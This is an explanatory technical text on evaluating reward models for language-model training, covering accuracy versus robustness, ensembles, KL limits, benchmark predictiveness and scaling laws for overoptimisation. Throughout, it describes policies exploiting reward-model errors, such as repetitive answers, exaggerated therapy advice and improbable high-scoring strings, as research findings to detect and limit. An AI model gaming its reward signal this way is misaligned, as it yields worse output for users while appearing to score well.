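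The test also measured how often a reward model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings of a prompt. The Skywork model gave the same ranking 58% of the time, and the large language model only 16%. A model that ignores the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so high consistency alone doesn't show that a model judges responses well. Two implicit reward models trained with DPO were about as consistent as the Skywork model, at 56% and 59%, but picked the best response only about 30% of the time, not far above chance.

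These scores probably understate how well reward models serve real users. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and whether a response fits a requested style is a matter of degree. Zhou and Li used other language models to filter the items and checked a fifth of them by hand, but the highest achievable score may still be well below 100%.

### What more comparisons from the same source could fix

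More comparisons from the same source can fix errors about features that already vary in the data. The length shortcut is partly such an error. In WebGPT, annotators preferred the shorter response in about 44% of pairs, so the data contain plenty of evidence for separating length from quality.

Progress can be much slower when the source offers little variation. The limit that Pukdee and colleagues prove typically falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a source with a quarter of the connectivity needs sixteen times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If connectivity is zero, no number of comparisons from that source is enough, and the developer needs different ones, such as pairs that differ in the missing feature or the same pair under a different prompt.

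More labels from the same annotators also cannot correct a taste that those annotators share, and would only reinforce it in the reward model. New wording is an intermediate case, because more data from one source will cover more ways of saying the same thing. This should help an implicit reward model, but using an ordinary scoring layer deals with the problem more directly.

A developer can tell which case applies by collecting a small test set from the setting where the reward model will be used. If accuracy on both this set and the original held-out set rises as the training set grows, more of the same data still helps. If accuracy rises only on the original set, as it did in *WorldPM* when the test used other people's preferences, the next comparisons should come from a different source. A test set of 1,000 comparisons is large enough to reveal gaps as big as those between the helpfulness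 datasets.

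## Does a better held-out score make a better target for optimisation?

Held-out accuracy is an average over pairs of typical responses. Optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, including those the reward model overrates most. A reward model that makes few but large errors can therefore have high held-out accuracy and still be a poor target.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reward model X scores 99% of responses at their exact true quality, but gives the other 1%, which are all of average quality, a score of 10. Only 2% of pairs contain an overrated response, and X ranks half of those correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. Reward model Y scores every response at its true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.73, so its accuracy is 80%. The table shows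 the average true quality of the response that each model scores highest out of N.

| N | Chance that X picks an overrated response | Quality with X (99% accurate) | Quality with Y (80% accurate) | Quality with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 | 2.03 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 2.62 | 3.24 |

In a test on 1,000 comparisons, reward model X would make only about ten mistakes and reward model Y about 200. X is also the better choice for best-of-16, but it is much worse than Y for best-of-100. About 63% of random sets of a hundred responses include at least one that X overrates, and X then always picks an overrated response.

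Log loss would be a better warning sign than accuracy. X makes ten mistakes, each with a margin of about −9, so each adds about 9 to the total loss. Validation loss might therefore predict how much optimisation a reward model can withstand, but the findings of two early papers conflict on whether it does.

### Equal loss and equal robustness

Gao and colleagues hypothesised in 2022 that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, a developer could use validation loss alone to compare a small model trained on many comparisons with a large one trained on few. To test this, they plotted the validation loss of proxy reward models of many sizes, trained on different amounts of data, against the gold score of the best of 1,000 responses. They describe the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

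Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on the same noise-free comparisons and with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The validation losses varied slightly, but this variation didn't predict which models would be overoptimised. In best-of-N sampling, the model with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

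These findings are compatible because they concern very different ranges of loss. Suppose validation loss and robustness have a correlation of 0.9 across a wide range of models. If a developer compares only models whose losses vary a tenth as much, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.2. Five models are far too few to detect a correlation that weak.

Averaging also hides the differences that Coste and colleagues saw. Most points in Gao and colleagues' plot are averages over several seeds, so an unusually fragile model would hardly show. The hypothesis may well be true of the average model of a given size trained on a given amount of data. But it fails as a rule for choosing between individual models with similar losses, which a developer has to do after training the same model with several seeds.

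### Combining reward models with different errors

If reward models from different seeds overrate different responses, a developer can use them to check one another. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models and combined the scores R₁ to R₅ of each response in three ways:

- mean: the average of the five scores
- worst case: the lowest of the five scores
- uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ is a constant.

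Suppose one ensemble member gives a response of quality 0 a score of 10, and the other four give it 0. The mean is 2, which is high enough for the response to be selected sometimes. The worst-case score is 0, which is correct. The variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 2 − 0.5 × 16 = −6. All three methods fail if every member gives the response a 10.

The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Some reward models trained on accurate gold labels, and others on data with 25% of the labels flipped. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three kinds of ensemble (mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) beat the average single reward model. They raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles showed no overoptimisation,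 but the mean ensemble still showed some when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that its final score was lower. The policies trained against single reward models produced long, repetitive answers. For example, when asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, one policy repeatedly wrote that the airport was a major hub.

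Disagreement between ensemble members supports this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew by about 2.5 times when the policy optimised their mean score, so the policy was moving towards responses that only some members rated highly. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

An ensemble takes more compute to run, since every member has to score every response, though four members did nearly as well as five. The largest reward models in these experiments had 1.3 billion parameters. Like weight averaging, an ensemble can't remove errors that all its members share.

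### What a low error can guarantee

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model's low error on the data does not guarantee a good policy after optimisation. We can see why in a simple case with one prompt, true rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy that is free to write only the response the reward model scores highest. The error here is the average absolute difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, over responses drawn from the data.

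Suppose a worthless response makes up one in a million of the data. A reward model that scores it 1.1 and scores everything else correctly has an average error of about 0.000001. The optimised policy always produces this response and gets a true reward of 0, although it could have got 1. This can happen at any average error above zero if some worthless response is rare enough, and in text almost every possible response is that rare.

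A low enough average error guarantees a near-optimal policy if no response is rare. If every response makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, no score can be wrong by more than ε/p, so the optimised policy's reward is within 2ε/p of the best possible. For language, p is so small that these bounds are too loose to be useful.

Limiting the optimisation gives a more useful guarantee. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model can only select responses that the policy has sampled, so selection can make a response at most N times as likely. If the reward model's average error on the policy's own responses is ε, the average true reward of the selected responses is at most 2Nε below what selecting with perfect scores would give. With an error of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.032 for best-of-16. For best-of-1,000 the limit is 2, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

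A limit on KL divergence protects against reward model errors much less than best-of-16 sampling does, because it restricts the average change in the policy and not the change for each response. With a divergence of only 4.3 nats, a policy can go from writing a particular response once in 22,000 samples to writing it half the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore concentrate on a rare error that best-of-16 would almost never sample.

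### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Experiments are needed to show how often failures like these occur. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's comparisons. They also optimised a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

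Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share of the gain in best-of-N sampling and 0.64 in reinforcement learning, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Accuracy alone would determine the outcome if every reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, like Y's. Wen and colleagues derived the relationship for this case and found that real reward models with similar accuracy did not follow it consistently.

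They also tested which comparisons make accuracy most informative. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted best when the preferred response was among the highest-ranked and the other was of middling rank. For best-of-N sampling, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. One would expect this difference if stronger optimisation moves the policy towards the highest-quality responses, where errors on ordinary pairs matter less. Using more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

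The correlations probably overstate the value of accuracy. Flipping labels produces reward models that differ mostly in the amount of noise, whereas reward models used in practice also differ in their data and starting model. All ten started from the same network, so any error they shared would count as correct.

RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more varied collection. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. Most prompts have one correct response out of four, and most of the responses came from 20 language models.

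| Subset | Prompts | What makes a response correct | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint | Programs, then by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | The answer is right | Majority vote of models, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a rubric requires | GPT-4o with the rubric, then by hand |
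| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers | By hand |

To test whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is, the team had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, trained only on example answers, generated the responses. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. Scores on the factuality subset were the best predictor. Scores on the focus and ties subsets were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

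The choice of policy helped make the relationship visible. The team had tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore good evidence for best-of-16 with a policy whose answers vary in quality, but not for choosing among thousands of responses, where rare errors matter far more.

### Where the prediction fails

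Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models for reinforcement learning. The policy was the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table gives the range of results for each of four groups. "Matching" means the reward model came from the Tulu family and its training prompts included those used in reinforcement learning.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
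|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, decent to good | 9 | 50–69% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matching, poor | 3 | 6–42% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Started from Llama Instruct | 3 | 69–73% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 66–67% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very low benchmark scores did predict failure, as the worst reward model, which scored 6%, left the policy far below where it started. But between benchmark scores of 49.8% and 68.5%, the results of reinforcement learning levelled off at around 60. Across the nine models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and final policy performance works out to −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. For best-of-16, the correlation across the same nine models is 0.72, but it drops to 0.35 without the weakest one.

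One reason for the plateau may be that the policy had little more to gain. A Tulu model trained by DPO on the same preferences averaged 60.3, so any decent reward model may be enough to reach that level. Scoring only each policy's best checkpoint may also hide differences between the reward models.

The three reward models in the third row had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but they barely improved the policy in reinforcement learning. This is a more serious problem for anyone who picks a reward model from a leaderboard. Malik and colleagues attribute it to a difference in lineage between reward model and policy, and a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. They advise training one's own model with the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the published reward model.

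Llama Instruct and Tulu share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, which makes the drop more striking. But three reward models, all from a single other lineage, are not enough to show how general it is. The experiment also didn't establish the cause. The team found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own family, which could affect the policy's training, but didn't test whether this explains the drop.

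### Accurate scores that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy can be misleading. A reward model may rank the policy's responses correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little signal to learn from during reinforcement learning.

A reward model that ranks more pairs correctly can improve a policy more slowly. Suppose responses A, B and C are in order of true quality, best first, and the policy produces A and B half the time each and almost never produces C. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which ranks B and C the wrong way round. Each update shifts probability from B to A in proportion to the difference between their scores, so the policy initially improves 100 times as fast with the second model.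 The first model is slower because its large score differences are between C, which the policy almost never produces, and the other two responses.

The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses y and y′ drawn from the policy for the same prompt:

Var(r) = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))².

Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them, because multiplying a model's scores by ten raises their variance a hundredfold without making the model any better at telling responses apart.

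Their Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the average variance to the power −⅓, so if one reward model has a thousandth of another's variance, its limit is ten times as long. High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, because the actual time can exceed the limit. The theorem covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small updates, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

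Theorem 2 shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one gives a very high score to a single good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. Theorem 3 shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. Both theorems assume a tabular policy, in which each response has its own adjustable parameter, so learning about one response doesn't generalise to others. They show that such reward models exist, but not that accurate ones usually make progress slow.

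In the experiment, the team used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of prompts for which both responses came from the policy. They also made a compressed version of the gold model, which kept its rankings but shrank the differences between scores. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the gold model.

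| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no policy responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Testing the proxies on UltraFeedback's responses would rank the first one last, although it was the best at judging the policy's own responses. After one epoch of reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of response) predicted the gain better, with a correlation of 0.94.

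The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed gold model than with the less accurate proxies. Even the ordinary gold model was a worse target than a proxy in the first couple of epochs, but with longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall. So variance mainly affects how quickly the policy improves, while accuracy affects how much it can improve before the reward model's errors stop or reverse the gains.

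The correlations come from only six reward models (the five proxies and the compressed gold model). The compressed gold model has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, which helps make accuracy look harmful. Razin and colleagues say the relationship could be different with other reward models. They also tested four public reward models on several policies. The least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the gold score, because high variance does not help when the differences between scores are wrong.

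Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the differences between scores. This fits Malik and colleagues' results, in which the Llama reward models were good at choosing among responses but poor at training the policy. Low reward variance on the Tulu policy's responses could be the reason, but the variance would have to be measured to check.

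*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models in its experiments performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. Other reward models scored the results, so the finding depends on how well those scores measure quality. Like the variance results, it supports testing a reward model by training a language model with it before relying on it, but gives little reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

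### Which measurements predict human votes

All of these experiments evaluated policies with gold models or standard tests, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues used human votes in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. Nine public reward models each chose responses to 8,000 prompts, from 16 candidates per prompt, and the researchers used each model's choices to train a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models in 12,190 blind votes.

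The team checked which measurements of a reward model predicted the popularity of the language model it had helped to train. One set of measurements used 16,038 earlier human votes on pairs of responses. The other used 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, where a program or answer key could check whether each response was correct.

Plain accuracy on the human votes best predicted the outcome. Measures of whether a reward model ranks whole language models in the right order, such as Spearman's rank correlation, were almost unrelated to it. A reward model can get that order right when its scores are averaged over thousands of responses, even if it is often wrong about the individual pairs that training depends on. Accuracy on the correctness data predicted the outcome somewhat less well, but held up better when the team adjusted the votes for style.

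A public benchmark could be a poor guide to how well a reward model works as a training target. Both of the original Skywork-Reward models scored above 92% on RewardBench. The language models trained on responses selected by these reward models had Arena scores of 1176 and 1173, no better than the 1178 of the Llama model before training. The language model trained with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216.

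Frick and colleagues also divided the human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The concern is the same as with rare overrated responses, but a developer can measure accuracy by category with an ordinary test set.

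With nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. The true range is wider, because the team tried many combinations of metric and category, and the best result among many is partly luck. The comparison is also limited as evidence about reinforcement learning because it used DPO. Each reward model only chose among responses that the original Llama model had already written, so the policy could not search for new responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that measures which did poorly here, such as the quality of the highest-scoring response when a reward model picks from more and more candidates, may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

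## How far can a reward model trained on a given amount of data be optimised?

As optimisation moves a policy away from its starting point, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality usually rises more slowly, peaks and then falls. Training the reward model on more data makes the peak higher and moves it further from the starting point. In 2022 Gao and colleagues found formulas for the rise and fall in true quality, and in September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons in the training data.

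### Formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Two formulas fitted their curves:

- best-of-N sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β are positive, and their values differ between the two methods. In best-of-N sampling, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. In reinforcement learning, α is the gold score at 1 nat, because log 1 is 0. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0.

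The measure d uses the square root of the KL divergence because, for small changes in the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the average reward grows in proportion to it. Reward should therefore be proportional to d at first. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave this explanation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for the nearly straight lines they saw when they plotted reward against d.

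Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the position and height of the peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score in best-of-N sampling peaks at 1.25 at 6.25 nats, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. It returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses. In reinforcement learning, if α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 at 55 nats and returns to zero at about 400 nats.

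In best-of-N sampling, halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as reward models grew. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size of reward model and vary only β. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data, so the paper gives no formula for the effect of data.

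The team chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. However, the formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses from the policy, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge.

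### What random error can explain

The simplest reason for true quality to lag behind the score is random error. Let a response's score S be its true quality X plus an error Z that is independent of X. The straight line that best predicts X from S has a slope equal to the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. Because X and Z are independent, that covariance is Var(X), and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). If X and Z are also normally distributed, the line gives the exact average quality of responses with a score of s:

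average of X given s = average of X + (s − average of S) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.5, quality makes up 2/3 of a gain in score. Selecting responses that score 3 above average therefore raises quality by 2, and the other 1 is error. If more training data halved the variance of the error, the same gain in score would raise quality by 2.4.

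The fraction is always positive, so this kind of error can't make quality fall. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that either the error had some other distribution or something besides independent error contributed. They think distribution shift accounts for most of the β term.

Other kinds of independent error can make quality fall as more responses are sampled. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores a random 1% of responses 10 points too high. The average quality of the chosen response is 1.5 for the best of 25, but only 0.8 for the best of 200, because a set of 200 usually contains a few overrated responses and the choice is then made among only those. It recovers to 1.5 for the best of 1,000, where there are about ten overrated responses to choose from.

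*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the fall can also be permanent. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of responses above a score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, because extremely high scores almost always come from extremely large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality eventually rises without limit.

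The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, seem to produce light-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. This makes heavy-tailed error an unlikely explanation for the falls in quality that researchers usually see, so distribution shift remains the more plausible main cause. But the test measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

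### A limit that depends on data and divergence

Aouad and colleagues ask how much quality any policy could gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Their theory uses a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. Each response has a probability p of being suitable for a given prompt. The developer chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the policy uses the labels to pick a suitable response. Its average gain over a policy that ignores the labels is at most

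σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof derives one limit from the data and another from the divergence.

1. The M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are suitable on average. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
2. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the suitable responses in the data. Let G be that response's reward minus the overall mean, or 0 if none is above the mean.
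3. For any positive t, e^(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − mean)) over the suitable responses in the data. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tG) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
4. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tG is no larger than the average of e^(tG). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average gain is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).
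5. For the divergence, a standard inequality says that the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. The old policy ignores the rewards, so setting f to t × (reward − mean) limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K).

Both limits apply, so the smaller one determines the result. The table gives the limit from the data for an illustrative p of 0.01. The third column is the KL budget at which the two limits are equal, and the last column is the N at which best-of-N sampling uses up that budget.

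| Comparisons | Largest gain, in standard deviations | KL budget | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.87 | 4.1 nats | 165 |
| 30,000 | 3.58 | 6.4 nats | 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 nats | 16,000 |

Increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on a policy's gain by only 0.59 standard deviations. It also raises the useful KL budget by 2.3 nats, which in best-of-N sampling means about ten times as many responses. With a budget of 2 nats, no policy can gain more than 2 standard deviations, and collecting more than 3,000 comparisons would not raise that limit.

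Aouad and colleagues also prove that comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses can get within a constant factor of the upper limit. When M and K are very large, the gain approaches σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. At ordinary sizes the gap can be wider. With a p of 0.01, this part of the theorem applies only to 80,000 comparisons or more, and at 300,000 the formula gives 2.0 standard deviations, about half the upper limit.

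The paper recommends a KL budget that grows with log(pM), because a larger one risks overoptimisation. But the theorem doesn't imply that quality falls beyond this budget. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected true reward given the labels, so optimising it harder never lowers quality on average. The case for stopping there is based on the drops in quality that researchers have observed with real reward models.

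The model also leaves out generalisation to new responses. Its rewards are independent, so comparing two responses gives the policy no information about a third that is not in the data. A real reward model learns features that many responses share and mostly scores text outside its training data. It could therefore exceed the limit by learning a rule that applies widely, or fall well short of it by learning a wrong one. The constant p only roughly represents how well comparisons carry over between prompts, so the figures in the table show how slowly the limit grows and are not forecasts for a particular dataset.

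### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model. They scored 8,192 new responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried many values of N up to 8,192, and recorded each proxy's peak average gold score. They fitted a curve of the form a + b × f(M) to the results for ten amounts of data. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score each choice of f explained in best-of-N sampling.

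| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% |

Curves based on √M or M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy without noise, they explained 80% and 57% of the variation, respectively. The noisy labels differed from the noise-free ones in 33.6% of pairs. The results are therefore good evidence that the peak grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, even when many labels are wrong.

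They are weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits about as well, and with noisy labels it fits slightly better. With a and b free to vary, the two curves differ at the midpoint of this range by only about 4% of the total rise, so they are hard to tell apart. With noise-free labels, the square root fits the larger proxies' results significantly better than log M, but a developer choosing how many comparisons to collect would reach nearly the same decision with either curve.

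Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts also grew, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement probably came from the wider range of prompts, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of having more comparisons. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would presumably have helped much less.

All the labels came from a gold model, and the optimisation was milder than in most training. The team tested best-of-N sampling and a method that gives more weight to higher-scoring responses, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, both methods use only responses that the original policy had written. The team also found each peak using gold scores, which a developer doesn't have.

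### Limiting the KL divergence

A developer who can't see the peak can still limit how far the policy moves, either by ending training at a chosen KL divergence or by subtracting the usual KL penalty, λ times the divergence, from the reward. If d is the square root of the divergence and the score rises by s for each unit of d, the reward minus the penalty is s × d − λ × d², which is highest at d = s/(2λ). With s = 1, this holds the policy at 6.25 nats when λ is 0.2 and at 25 nats when λ is 0.1. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001, which at the same slope would allow 250,000 nats. Their divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, and they say the penalty probably had very little effect.

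Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning runs with different KL penalties and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so they liken the effect to early stopping. Penalised runs reached higher proxy scores at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

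To set the limit, a developer needs to know roughly where quality peaks. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. A developer might therefore find the limit with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one, though the evidence covers only two sizes. A limit found with best-of-N sampling would be much too strict for reinforcement learning, which produces far more divergence for the same gain.

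Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model could make any KL limit ineffective. Suppose the initial policy writes a worthless response once in 100 million samples, and the reward model gives it a score of a million. A new policy that writes it once in 100,000 samples raises the average score by about 10, with a KL divergence from the initial policy of less than 0.0001 nats. Kwa and colleagues searched for improbable strings to which the 7-billion-parameter reward model gives high scores. A KL limit would work well against the best string they found, which was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03.

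### Checking with a second reward model

A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, can show when the policy has begun to exploit the first model's errors. If the two models' errors are independent, selecting responses by the first score raises the second score, on average, by as much as it raises quality. Any errors the models share can raise both scores without raising quality. For example, suppose the variance is 1 for quality, 0.25 for an error common to both models and 0.25 for each model's own error, all independent and normally distributed. When selection raises the first score by 3, the second rises by 2.5 and quality by 2 on average, so the second score reveals only half of the first score's overestimate of the gain in quality.

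Bai and colleagues ran the split-data test that Lambert describes in his lecture, using policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. With a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on each half of the comparisons, the two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model being optimised gave the higher score. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest one.

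Because of shared errors, the researchers do not treat the test as conclusive. They used it to study robustness, but a developer could turn it into a stopping rule by ending training when the second score stops rising. Dividing the data leaves each reward model with half the comparisons, but under the law of Aouad and colleagues, this should lower the limit only slightly. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, the limit falls from 4.17 standard deviations to 4.00.

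A reward model's scores can also be a warning sign when they exceed those in its training data. In an early version of their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparisons, but their helpfulness scores were well inside it. Annotators had picked the more harmful response at each step, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

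Any such check has to run often enough to catch overoptimisation early. *EvalStop* (2026) simulated training jobs that stop when an outside evaluation detects overoptimisation. Evaluating after every 30% of a job detected it so late that stopping saved less than 1%. Evaluating after every 15% was a reasonable balance in those simulations, but the right interval for a real policy depends on how quickly its quality falls.

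### Fresh human labels

Asking people to compare responses from different stages of training is the most direct way to measure true quality. With 1,000 comparisons between two saved versions of the policy, the share that favour the later one has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If only 45% favour it, the decline in quality is very unlikely to be chance. Bai and colleagues found in such comparisons that their policies improved substantially during training, but people's ratings did not match what the reward models predicted. The cost of these comparisons limits how often a developer can run them.

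New labels are more useful if the developer also retrains the reward model on them. The optimised policy writes the high-scoring responses that were rare in the original data, so comparing them gives the reward model the examples it most lacks. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week. The comparisons became harder as the responses improved, and the final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the earliest models but 67% accurate on those from the latest. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team collected comparisons from several saved versions of the policy at once.

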